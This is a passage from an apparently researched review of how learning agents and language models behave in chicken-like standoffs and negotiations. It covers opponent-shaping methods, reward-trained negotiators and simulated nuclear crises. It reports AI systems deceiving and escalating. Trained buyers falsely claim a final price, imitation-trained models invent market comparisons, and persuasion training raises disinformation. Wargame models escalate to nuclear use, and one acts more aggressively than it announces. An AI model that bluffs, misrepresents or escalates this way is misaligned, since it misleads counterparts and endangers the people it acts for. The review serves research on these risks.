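But they may not get there gradually. If two drivers each start with a 50% chance of going straight, with an anticipation rate of 10 and an ordinary learning rate of 1, the first-order formula changes A's underlying number by about 370 in a single update. A's chance of swerving is then so close to zero that later updates have practically no effect. The exact formula changes the number by only 2.5, which gives A a 92% chance of going straight. The change is smaller because the exact formula accounts for B's probability of going straight being unable to fall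 below zero. Once B is expected to swerve, further pressure achieves nothing, but the first-order formula still counts it as useful.

### Hutter's experiments with drivers who see each other's plans

These numbers don't carry over directly to Hutter's drivers, because each driver has four probabilities rather than one. The four probabilities govern how often a driver predicts its opponent and how it responds. To stop the two drivers from predicting each other forever, Hutter required each to act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand. Each driver updated its parameters after every round, using exact expected payoffs. A run lasted 1,000 updates, and he repeated each set-up 100 times.

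He tested LOLA alongside SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping), a method that Letcher and colleagues introduced in 2018 to make LOLA less "arrogant", meaning less prone to press ahead on the assumption that the opponent will adapt. SOS scales the shaping term down whenever it conflicts too strongly with the rest of the calculation.

When one driver had an anticipation rate of 3 and the other a rate of 1, the driver with the higher rate usually won. With SOS, it won by learning to drive straight whatever the other driver did. The other driver could anticipate this and learned to swerve. Training produced this never-yield policy even though the winning driver could still have swerved.

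When both drivers had the same rate, the results depended on the method. At low rates, one went straight and the other swerved, as with naive learners. Two LOLA learners at intermediate rates most often learned to swerve for each other. Two SOS learners did not do measurably better than naive ones, whatever the rate. Hutter also ran a repeated game in which drivers remembered the last round instead of predicting the next move. Mutual swerving was more common in that game over a wide range of rates.

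All these results use the exact formulas. With the first-order versions originally proposed, high anticipation rates led both LOLA and SOS learners to crash. Hutter explains that the safeguard in SOS fails because it only keeps the learner from going against a gradient (the direction of steepest improvement) calculated from the opponent's anticipated next step. When both drivers are going straight, the naive gradient favours swerving. But at a high enough anticipation rate, the learner calculates its gradient as if the opponent had begun to swerve, so this gradient favours going straight, and the safeguard protects that wrong direction.

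Hutter then looked at the choice facing principals who each submit a learner with a fixed anticipation rate and receive its score in the last round. The table gives the average score of the LOLA learner on the left against the one at the top. The margins of error range from almost zero to about 4 points.

| | Against rate 1 | Against rate 3 | Against rate 10 | Against rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
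| Rate 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| Rate 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| Rate 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| Rate 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 is the best choice against every rate in the table, within the margins of error. It beats a rate of 1 by 33.0 to 9.8 and takes nearly everything from rates of 10 and 30. Looking further ahead is harmful, and a learner with a rate of 10 gets nothing against one with a rate of 1. Hutter's explanation is that a low rate gives little advantage over naive learning, while a learner with a high rate extrapolates the opponent's current direction for much longer than the opponent keeps to it.

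If both principals make the best choice, they get 21.2 points each on average, barely more than the 20 they would get from naive learners. The scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 19 points, which suggests that most runs still ended with one driver near 40 and the other near 0. The principals have replaced one contest over who yields with another, but crashes were rare, since the two scores in each pairing add up to about 40 or slightly more, and a crash would give the pair −60.

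### LOLA and M-FOS head to head

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament between learning methods, played with the harsher scoring mentioned earlier: 0 each if both swerve, 1 for winning, −1 for yielding and −100 for a crash.

Their own method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole training run as one long game. A small neural network takes the policies both drivers used last time and outputs M-FOS's next policy. The opponent then makes its usual update, and the process repeats 100 times. The researchers trained the network to maximise its total score over the 100 steps, so it could learn to influence the opponent many updates ahead. Unlike LOLA, M-FOS doesn't need a formula for how the opponent learns.

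The tournament also included M-MAML, which learns a good starting policy and then updates like a naive learner. The table gives both agents' scores for each pairing.

| Pairing | First method's score | Second method's score |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA against naive | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA against itself | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS against naive | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| M-FOS against itself | −0.01 | −0.01 |
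| M-FOS against M-MAML | 0.86 | −1.08 |
| LOLA against M-MAML | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| M-MAML against naive | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| M-MAML against itself | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Naive against itself | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two drivers' scores add up to −200 if they crash and 0 otherwise, so the sum of their scores determines the crash rate in each pairing. LOLA earns 0.94 against a naive learner, which gets −0.97. These add up to only −0.03, so the two almost never crash. LOLA goes straight, and the naive learner gives way.

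LOLA scores −85.96 against itself, which means the two copies crash about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues observed that from most random starting points, LOLA goes straight with high probability after a single update. This gets nearly the maximum score against a naive learner, but two LOLA learners both go straight, each following a strategy that depends on the other adapting.

M-FOS loses to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. M-FOS starts from a random policy, and by the time it can respond, LOLA is already going straight. The best response is then to yield, and M-FOS, which is trained purely for its own score, has learned to yield.

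The result reverses when M-FOS can also choose its opening policy. M-FOS then earns 0.5 and LOLA gets −1.5. These scores are possible only if the two crash about once in 200 rounds and, in almost all the others, M-FOS goes straight and LOLA swerves. LOLA therefore yields to an opponent that goes straight from the beginning, although Lu and colleagues suggest that it keeps going straight whatever its opponent does. Its tendency to go straight depends on how play begins, so it isn't a commitment. Choosing the opening policy matters for the same reason that committing first does in Schelling's account.

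M-FOS scores −0.01 against itself, so the two copies hardly ever crash, but the score doesn't show how they avoid it. If both swerve, each gets 0. If one always wins and the other always loses, their average is also 0, which is how naive learners reach the same score. The researchers began training M-FOS against naive learners only and gradually replaced them with copies of M-FOS, rather than using plain self-play throughout, because training against copies from the start tends to be unstable.

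### Does a consistent view of the opponent prevent crashes?

When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly treats the other as naive. To correct this, a learner could model its opponent as a LOLA learner, or as a learner that models others as LOLA learners, and so on. This approach is called higher-order LOLA, but its calculations don't always converge.

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shortcut called Consistent LOLA (COLA), which trains two neural networks to produce the drivers' updates. It adjusts the networks until each driver's update is the right response to the update the other will actually make. Neither driver is then mistaken about how the other learns.

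Willi and colleagues tested chicken with the same payoffs as in the M-FOS tournament. At high anticipation rates, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed, while COLA learned to swerve. Higher-order LOLA, exact LOLA, and an unrelated method called competitive gradient descent also learned to swerve, so consistency probably didn't prevent the crashes. Exact LOLA still treats its opponent as naive, and Willi and colleagues prove that competitive gradient descent isn't consistent either. At high rates, higher-order LOLA was even less consistent than ordinary LOLA. Chicken was the only game they tested in which exact and first-order LOLA behaved differently, which fits the earlier calculation, where the first-order formula produced a far larger jump.

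Consistency didn't remove arrogance in other games. Willi and colleagues tested a theory that LOLA is arrogant because its model of its opponent is wrong. In a simple game where each player gains by raising its own number but both lose if the sum is too high, COLA's learners still abandoned outcomes that naive learners would have kept. The researchers conclude that arrogance is a basic open problem for opponent shaping.

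The exact version of LOLA isn't reliably safe either. It crashed in 86% of rounds in the tournament run by Lu and colleagues, who define LOLA by the exact formula, but it swerved in the COLA experiments with the same payoffs. The formula alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome. Step sizes, starting policies and training length could all contribute. A developer who tested only one configuration could easily misjudge how the method behaves.

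### Later work on opponent shaping

LOLA relies on calculations that become impractical for large models, and for several years researchers tested shaping in chicken only on very small agents. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the idea behind M-FOS to their two-billion-parameter language model. Two copies of the model play five episodes of 20 rounds each. One copy, the naive learner, updates after every episode. The other, the shaper, updates only after all five, so its score includes the effects of its play on what the naive learner learns. The shaper receives only the last round's moves and a count of earlier outcomes, not its opponent's parameters.

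The shaper earned 2.98 points a round and its opponent 1.01, close to the 3 and 1 of a complete one-sided win. Early in training, it sharply reduced how often it swerved, which left the other copy to learn to yield. Chance had decided the winner between two naive learners, but the shaper won every time. It won with an average of 2.95 points even against opponents that initially went straight about three-quarters of the time. The check with the renamed moves showed that the extra information alone doesn't explain this advantage.

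These experiments paired each shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show what would happen if both principals submitted shapers. Both shapers would have the same reason to stop swerving early. Lu and colleagues found that this can be disastrous when LOLA plays itself, but their result for M-FOS shows that it isn't always.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a more recent method, Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025. The method adds a term to the usual measure of how good an action is. This term favours actions that also benefit the other players when the learner has been doing better than expected, and actions that harm them when it has been doing worse. In chicken, it could therefore push towards swerving, whereas LOLA's shaping term can't. Advantage Alignment also works with more than two agents, continuous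 actions and incomplete information, but that doesn't show how it would fare in chicken against an opponent that never yields.

### What exact calculations leave out

In the chicken experiments with LOLA, SOS, COLA and M-FOS, the program calculated expected payoffs directly from the drivers' probabilities of swerving, so the learners didn't have to crash to find out the penalty. So when two LOLA learners crash 86% of the time with a penalty of 100 points, the cause is the learning rule rather than bad luck or a shortage of data.

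The successes are harder to generalise. With exact payoffs, even a 2% risk of a crash affects the first update, whereas an agent that learns from play may not encounter a rare crash for a long time. The one-sided split between naive learners, however, doesn't depend on exact calculation. The grid agents, the Chicken Coop populations and the language model all learned from play, and all produced that split or something close to it.

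Another simplification is that LOLA can read its opponent's parameters, which companies rarely reveal to competitors. The language-model shaper worked without them, so an agent that keeps learning from its encounters can be shaped even if its parameters are secret. Fixing the agent's parameters would prevent it from learning to yield under pressure, but also from unlearning a habit of going straight.

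The games also leave out most of what happens in a negotiation, since the agents choose between two moves with known payoffs and can't make intermediate offers or talk. All the agents lost points for crashing, so the results don't apply to systems that developers reward only for beating an opponent. The crash rates depend too heavily on the learning rates and starting policies to serve as estimates for deployed systems.

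None of these experiments tested the winners of separate training runs against each other, which is the case where the earlier calculation predicts a crash. Rachum and colleagues came closest when they moved trained agents into a new population, but the agents they met there were untrained and could still adapt. A deployed agent may meet one trained by another company, and that agent may also have learned that its opponents give way.

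## Language models trained to win negotiations

Language models rewarded for the deals they get learn to open with extreme offers, concede more selectively and call their offers final. In the evidence so far, they bargain hard but still yield. How long they benefit from holding out depends heavily on how the reward scores a failed negotiation.

In an early example, *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected a large set of negotiations between people and trained dialogue agents on them. In their game, two players divide books, hats and balls without knowing what each item is worth to the other. An agent that only imitates people learns to say what a person would probably say next. The agents negotiated much better when the researchers trained them to get the best result for themselves and had them choose their words with the same goal.

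### A buyer rewarded for low prices

The most detailed account of what such training does to a modern model is *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A verifiable reward is one that a program can calculate from the outcome, without anyone judging the conversation. The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the seller was a copy without the negotiation training. The two haggled over real Amazon products for up to six rounds. Each message contained private reasoning, a line of dialogue and a formal action, such as making an offer, accepting one or quitting.

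The buyer has a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|.

Buying at the seller's cost therefore scores 1, and paying the whole budget scores 0. Ending without a deal also scores 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget, the talks end and the buyer scores −1. For some products the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, so the buyer should walk away. The program also intercepts any reply in which the seller agrees to less than its cost, so the buyer can't profit from the seller's mistakes.

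In each of 60 training steps, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. The algorithm then reinforced the attempts that scored better than the others for the same product. Liu and colleagues describe four stages:

- Up to step 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Before training, it had opened close to its budget.
- Between steps 12 and 20, its openings were so low that sellers kept walking away. Conversations grew longer, and the share ending in a deal fell to its lowest point.
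- Between steps 20 and 30, it raised its opening offers slightly and deals recovered.
- From step 30, its openings fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

A developer who had stopped training at step 15 would have had a much more stubborn buyer. The buyer became less stubborn with further training because deadlocks scored nothing, a moderate deal scored something, and the seller could not go below its cost however long the buyer held out. Training against a seller that always gave in would not have corrected the stubbornness.

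In one negotiation over a bottle of cologne, the list price is $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24. The untrained buyer opens at $50, then offers $56 and tells the seller that this is its maximum. The seller accepts, and the buyer scores 0. The trained buyer opens at $10, rises to $25 and then offers $30, saying, "I can go no higher. That's my best offer." The seller accepts, which gives the buyer 79% of the available gain. The trained buyer yielded twice, and it could still have paid another $26 when it said it could go no higher.

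### Results against tougher sellers

Liu and colleagues tested the trained buyer on 128 new products. In some tests they also replaced the ordinary seller with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in others they told the original seller model to beg, insult the buyer or refuse to budge. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role.

| Seller | Trained buyer: deals | Trained buyer: average score | Trained buyer: share of the gain per deal | GPT-5.4 buyer: deals | GPT-5.4 buyer: average score |
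|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 0.77 | 84% | 92% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 0.41 | about 54% | 91% | 0.18 |
| Begging | 77% | 0.70 | about 91% | 89% | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 73% | 0.50 | about 68% | 64% | 0.23 |
| Unyielding | 40% | 0.12 | about 33% | 7% | 0.03 |

The approximate shares in the table correct for an apparent inconsistency in the paper. Liu and colleagues define their "bargained ratio" as the share of the gain that the buyer wins in completed deals. The figures for the ordinary seller fit this definition, since 84% of the gain in 92% of the talks gives an average score of 0.77. Against GPT-5.4, however, the ratio and the average score are both 0.408, although a quarter of the talks failed. In that test and those with the three hostile sellers, the ratio appears to be an average over all talks, with failures counted as zero. Dividing this average by the deal rate gives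 the approximate shares. The paper also gives a second, lower pair of scores for the GPT-5.4 buyer against the insulting and unyielding sellers, 0.126 and −0.001.

The trained buyer failed to reach a deal in 25% of talks with a GPT-5.4 seller, compared with 9% for the GPT-5.4 buyer, but the trained buyer scored more than twice as much. It also lost more deals with sellers that begged. It had learned to accept more failed talks in return for better prices.

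The unyielding seller is a weaker test of stubbornness than its name suggests, because it was not really committed to holding out. Its instructions were to refuse almost every offer and hold out for the maximum for itself, but it sold to the trained buyer in 40% of talks, at prices that left the buyer about a third of the gain.

The buyer also could not always end the standoff by giving in. In the cologne example, a seller holding out for the $70 list price is asking for $14 more than the buyer can pay. The untrained model broke its budget in 37% of its talks with the unyielding seller, while the trained buyer did so in 1%. Training had therefore produced something close to a rule of never yielding on the budget, but the principal had set that limit. A tester would have to fix the seller's price within the budget to find out whether the buyer would yield when it should.

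### How the reward treats a failed negotiation

Suppose a buyer and a seller have 100 points to divide, and the buyer can make one final demand. The most the seller will give up is private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so a demand for 25 points succeeds 75% of the time and a demand for 75 points succeeds 25% of the time. The table shows the buyer's average score under two rewards.

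| Buyer demands | Chance of a deal | Average score if no deal scores 0 | Average score if no deal scores −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 4 |
| 25 | 75% | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 25% | 18.75 | −18.75 |

If a failed negotiation scores 0, the best demand is 50, and half of all negotiations fail. With a 50-point penalty for failure, the best demand drops to 25, and a quarter fail. For a penalty of k points, the best demand is (100 − k)/2. Only the difference in score between a deal and no deal matters, so a developer could get the same result as the 50-point penalty by leaving failures at 0 and adding 50 points to every completed deal.

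The same gap determines when a buyer should accept a poor offer. Suppose the seller's current offer is worth 20 points to the buyer, but the buyer would get 80 if it held out and the seller gave in. If failure scores 0, the buyer should hold out when the seller is more than 25% likely to give in, but that threshold rises to about 54% if failure scores −50.

Under the reward that Liu and colleagues used, a buyer scores 0 for accepting an offer at exactly its budget and 0 for walking away. The buyer therefore has nothing to lose by refusing, even if the seller will almost certainly not lower the price. Bargaining at that limit is no longer a game of chicken, because failing to reach a deal, the equivalent of a crash, is no worse than yielding. A buyer who badly needs the product would be worse off without a deal.

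People seem to care about getting the goods they want as well as about the price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 180 participants saw pairs of negotiations and said which was better. The researchers then fitted a score with three parts: the buyer's saving, how far the seller came down from its opening price, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. This score predicted people's choices better than profit alone, reaching 0.80 compared with 0.68 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

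The score's three parts have similar weights, and a perfect match contributes 1.10 of the maximum 3 points. A buyer trained on this score would earn over a third of the maximum by getting the right product, even at the highest price it was willing to pay. If a failed negotiation scores 0, that buyer has much more reason to compromise than one rewarded only for savings. Oh and colleagues report that using the score as feedback, through prompts or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), raised deal rates in several models.

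### Slower concessions and selective ones

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, looked more closely at how concessions change. They used their method, SocialRL, to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in six settings. In two, the model negotiated how to divide goods, in the game of books, hats and balls and in another about camping supplies. In two more, it haggled over a price, with one setting based on Craigslist classified ads and the other on a simulated marketplace. In the last two, it negotiated a job contract or a meeting time. The model received a reward from 0 to 1 only at the end of each negotiation.

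The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each setting. The average score rose from 0.39 to 0.62. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about the same, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.71.

On Craigslist, reinforcement learning didn't work by itself. The untrained buyer opened below its target price in only 3% of games, so it had few chances to learn that low openings lead to better prices. Hua and colleagues therefore began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example negotiations, and then applied reinforcement learning. The table rescales the buyers' average offers across all listings to the price range of one listing, which has an asking price of $275 and a buyer's target of $209.

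| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After imitation | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

Imitation accounts for most of the drop in the opening offer. Reinforcement learning lowered it further and made the buyer raise its offer more slowly afterwards. The buyer trained only by imitation raised its offer by about $60 after the first one. The buyer trained by both methods opened at $111 and raised its offer by about $50, then $34, then $15, whereas a buyer that never yielded would have stayed at $111.

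The fully trained buyer moved by $98 over its first four offers, while the untrained buyer moved by $27. The trained buyer had more room to move because it started lower, and its fourth offer was still only about level with its target. The later averages may be slightly misleading because they include only the games that lasted that long.

When a negotiation covered several issues, the trained models gave way on those that mattered less to them. In job negotiations, the share of agreements that gave the worker its preferred workplace rose from 39% to around 70%. In matched examples, the trained worker held firm on position, workplace and company while it negotiated over salary and holiday. When dividing camping supplies, the model held out for a minimum amount of the goods worth most to it and gave up others. The share of games in which it conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%. Imitation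 alone had raised that share to 29.4%, apparently because the model copied agreeable behaviour without learning how much to give away.

Harder bargaining didn't always mean fewer deals. In the game of books, hats and balls, reinforcement learning reduced failed negotiations to 0.5%, from 4.5% for the model trained only by imitation. The imitation-only model had sometimes repeated nearly the same proposal until the other side left. Learning to make a different counteroffer after a refusal therefore led to better deals and made reaching a deal more likely.

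In the calendar setting, however, the trained agent scheduled a meeting less often, in 74% of games compared with 92% for a model trained in the marketplace setting. The researchers used that model as a stand-in for the agent before calendar training. The trained agent got the best possible slot in 38% of games, up from 16%, and scored zero in 35%, down from 63%.

A reward of zero can mean either no meeting or a meeting at the worst available time. If all the failed negotiations are among the zeros, meetings at the worst time fell from 55% of games to 9%, while games with no meeting rose from 8% to 26%. Both outcomes earn the same reward, but a principal who needs the meeting may strongly prefer a meeting at a bad time to no meeting.

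### Are the final offers final?

Hua and colleagues found that language models used phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" more often after reinforcement learning. In Craigslist negotiations, the share of the buyer's messages containing such language rose from 3% to 23%, although the paper's main discussion gives the later figure as 13.3%. The share rose from 1% to 11% in negotiations over camping supplies and from 2% to 43% in job negotiations.

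These figures show how often the model said it was firm, but not whether it then held firm. A Craigslist game lasted 4.6 turns on average. If the buyer sends one message per turn, 13.3% comes to about 0.6 firm messages per game, and 23% to about one. Both rates are as consistent with a buyer that makes one final offer near the end and stands by it as with one that says "final offer" and raises its price in the next message.

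A researcher could distinguish the two by collecting every supposedly final offer that the other side refused and recording whether the model then repeated it, walked away or improved it. The trained buyer's claim that it could pay no more than $30 for the cologne can't settle the matter either. The claim was false, because the buyer's budget was $56, but the seller accepted before anyone could learn whether the buyer would have paid more. In its private reasoning, the buyer had called the $30 offer a "strong pressure point".

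The training gives a model little reason to keep its word. The reward covers a single negotiation, so a model loses nothing by going back on a final offer if the deal is good. Unlike the long-lived players in the reputation models, it also doesn't benefit in later games from a reputation for firmness. Bluffing is therefore a plausible result, although a model might also learn to hold firm because that has usually worked.

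Reinforcement learning leads to tough talk in only some settings. In the game of books, hats and balls, imitation raised the share of firm messages from 2% to 23%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 2%. The model still became better at protecting the items it valued. Counting firm phrases would have missed this improvement, and in other settings it could make a flexible negotiator seem unwilling to yield.

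Another experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests that good results depend on responding to the other side. They trained models to write down the counterpart's preferences and how it would react to the next move. Models that predicted the reaction more accurately negotiated better, while accuracy about preferences made little difference. Such predictions would be useless to a model that never yielded. This result, the changing offers and the selective concessions suggest that the trained models bargain hard but flexibly, at least against the counterparts in these studies.

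### Training language models to split the roles in chicken

In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 language model on chicken itself. They rewarded it for reaching an equilibrium in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. This differs from training to win because the reward didn't depend on which driver came out ahead.

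In some of the training, the model answered questions such as what a player should do if the other had chosen a particular action. It gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. Since the right answer to an opponent going straight is to swerve, the model was learning to yield when necessary. Other training signals came from language models that assessed the players' behaviour and from comparisons between pairs of strategies that did or did not form an equilibrium.

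The model still had trouble settling who should yield. Talking beforehand didn't solve this, even over several rounds. The players' messages were coherent and generally aimed at an equilibrium, but their moves often failed to match. In the experiments with small learners, chance differences between two separate agents grew until one always went straight. Here, both players used the same parameters, so they differed less.

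The pairs reliably split the roles only when Huh and Mohapatra added another fine-tuned model, a "mechanism designer" that could add statements to the players' instructions and change the number of rounds of talk. An untrained designer wasn't enough. With the trained designer's rules and two rounds of talk, players from separate training runs also split the roles, and so did a fine-tuned player paired with an untrained one. A shared rule from outside can therefore settle who yields without either player becoming unyielding.

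The researchers also tried a war of attrition, in which two players wait until one surrenders. The prize was worth 5 points, and a player lost 2 points for waiting in the first round, 1 in the second, half a point in the third and so on. These losses could never total more than 4, so winning was worthwhile however long it took, and because they shrank each round, it was tempting to hold on. Before fine-tuning, both players sometimes surrendered at the same time, so neither got the prize. After fine-tuning, this no longer happened, and more games ended with only one player giving up.

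Only one of their experiments rewarded a player for its own score, and it used matching pennies, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They trained one player against a fixed opponent, and it learned to win more than its share. This result shows that a model can learn to exploit a predictable opponent, but it doesn't show whether the model would risk disaster to do so, because matching pennies has no crash that hurts both sides.

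### Effects on other behaviour

Training a model for one kind of negotiation doesn't always make it tougher in others. Hua and colleagues tested each of their trained models in the other five settings. Training on Craigslist raised the marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49 but slightly lowered the job and calendar scores. Training on calendar negotiations cut the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.17. The models seem to have learned tactics for particular kinds of bargaining rather than a general refusal to give way.

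Imitation training also raised a concern about honesty. The share of the Craigslist buyer's messages that compared the price with others on the market rose from 3.7% to 29.6%, although the buyer had no information about other prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some of the comparisons were invented and treat this as a limitation of the method.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied the same problem in contests for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about news stories. Simulated customers, voters or readers chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained each model on the more popular one. In a variant, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content, and human evaluators validated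 its accuracy.

The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem. Where the two training methods led to different results, it shows both.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0–7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9–30.0 | 23.0 | 24.5–25.0 |
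| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0–4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5–6.6 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2–1.4 |

Most of the rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. El and Zou highlight a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's rate in the same task fell under both training methods.

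Training also sometimes made a model more dishonest without making it more persuasive. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model in 50.08% of comparisons, practically a tie, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half. Llama's pitches did become more persuasive, including to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons.

These contests contain no standoff in which somebody has to yield, so they don't directly test stubbornness. El and Zou also measured harmful content only in the tasks they had trained the models for. They cite work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of unsafe examples made models behave harmfully in other areas. A negotiator rewarded for successful bluffs differs from those models because nobody deliberately gave it harmful examples to copy. To find out whether its dishonesty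 spreads, a developer would have to test it on tasks where it has nothing to win.

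## Language models tested in crises and bargaining without training to win

Researchers have also tested language models as released, without training them to win the game. These tests show a model's starting disposition, or at least its response to one particular briefing, but not how it would behave after being rewarded for winning. Models that played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises never chose a concession, but most models that played plain chicken swerved in more than nine rounds out of ten.

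### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Earlier wargames had suggested that language models escalate. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found escalation in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. But Payne argues that these studies typically used single decisions or simplified payoffs, which left little room for reputations to form.

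Each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, stating what it intended to do, and an action, which could be different. Both sides acted at the same time, then saw what the other had signalled and done. They could also look back over the last five turns, and further back for major deceptions.

This timing limits what the game can show about commitment. One passage of the paper describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to its detailed account of the procedure, each side sees the other's signal only on the next turn. If the detailed account is right, neither leader could show the other an irrevocable commitment before both acted. A signal could only build or damage a reputation for later turns.

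The models chose their actions from a list of 30, adapted from Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". They saw a verbal description of each option but not the number assigned to it. Eight concessions ran from −95 (complete surrender) to −5 (a symbolic gesture), and 0 meant returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven options covered pressure and war without nuclear weapons. The ten nuclear options began at 125 with a hint that nuclear weapons were under consideration, included a tactical strike on a military target at 450, and ended at 1000 with an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

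In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models may expect any concession to ruin their reputation.

The scoring may be another explanation, because it was closer to counting victories than to chicken with a heavy penalty for crashing. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the higher number, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. If the opponent played 80, answering with −5 lost slightly more territory than answering with 0, and the rules gave little in return. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the game ended in mutual destruction only if both chose 1000 on the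 same turn. The models didn't see the numbers, but they did see the results of each turn.

A side could also yield without choosing an action labelled a concession, because it lost territory whenever its action was milder than its opponent's. GPT-5.2 did this in the games without a deadline. It lost all four against other models, even though it often noted in its reasoning that they were exploiting its restraint. When it played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing ground. So the absence of concessions doesn't mean that every model followed a never-yield policy.

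### What the percentages count

Summaries of the study give different figures for nuclear use and for backing down because the paper counts several different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 95% | Games in which at least one side reached 450 (tactical nuclear use) or higher |
| 95% | Games in which both sides made nuclear signals |
| 76% | Games in which at least one side reached 850 (a threat to destroy cities) or higher |
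| 25% | Nuclear-level actions, out of 268, after which the opponent de-escalated |
| 18% | The same, for actions at 450 or higher |

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives 25% as the rate of backing down after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, 25% is the rate after nuclear-level actions of every kind, including mere signals, and the rate after tactical use is 18%. An appendix gives 4 turns out of 28, or 14%, for what seems to be the same rate. Five out of 28 would round to 18%, so the difference may be a single case.

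The 95% figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because it includes any game in which a side reached 450, and some options above 450 are threats rather than strikes. Payne reports three occasions on which a side threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's 241 threats and 29% of Claude's 34, even though GPT-5.2 was much worse at following through. Opponents that de-escalated only chose a less violent action and never conceded anything. These rates also don't show what the threats achieved, because opponents might have de-escalated just as often without them.

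At low levels of the escalation ladder, 84% of Claude's signals matched its actions. Between 200 and 500 on the ladder, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. This is the reverse of bluffing, where a player threatens more than it will do. It doesn't work as a commitment either, because an escalation the other side doesn't expect can't persuade it to yield in advance. This helped Claude because the scoring rewarded the gap between the two sides' actions.

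### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond the 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win, but six of them ended in a knockout well before then. Against other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six deadline games, while GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games.

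GPT-5.2 won by escalating. Its median peak rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between the last two steps before all-out war). It crossed the tactical threshold in every deadline game, compared with 17% of the open-ended ones. It reached 1000 twice, after choosing 950 and 725, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of 1000, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believed the other was about to strike.

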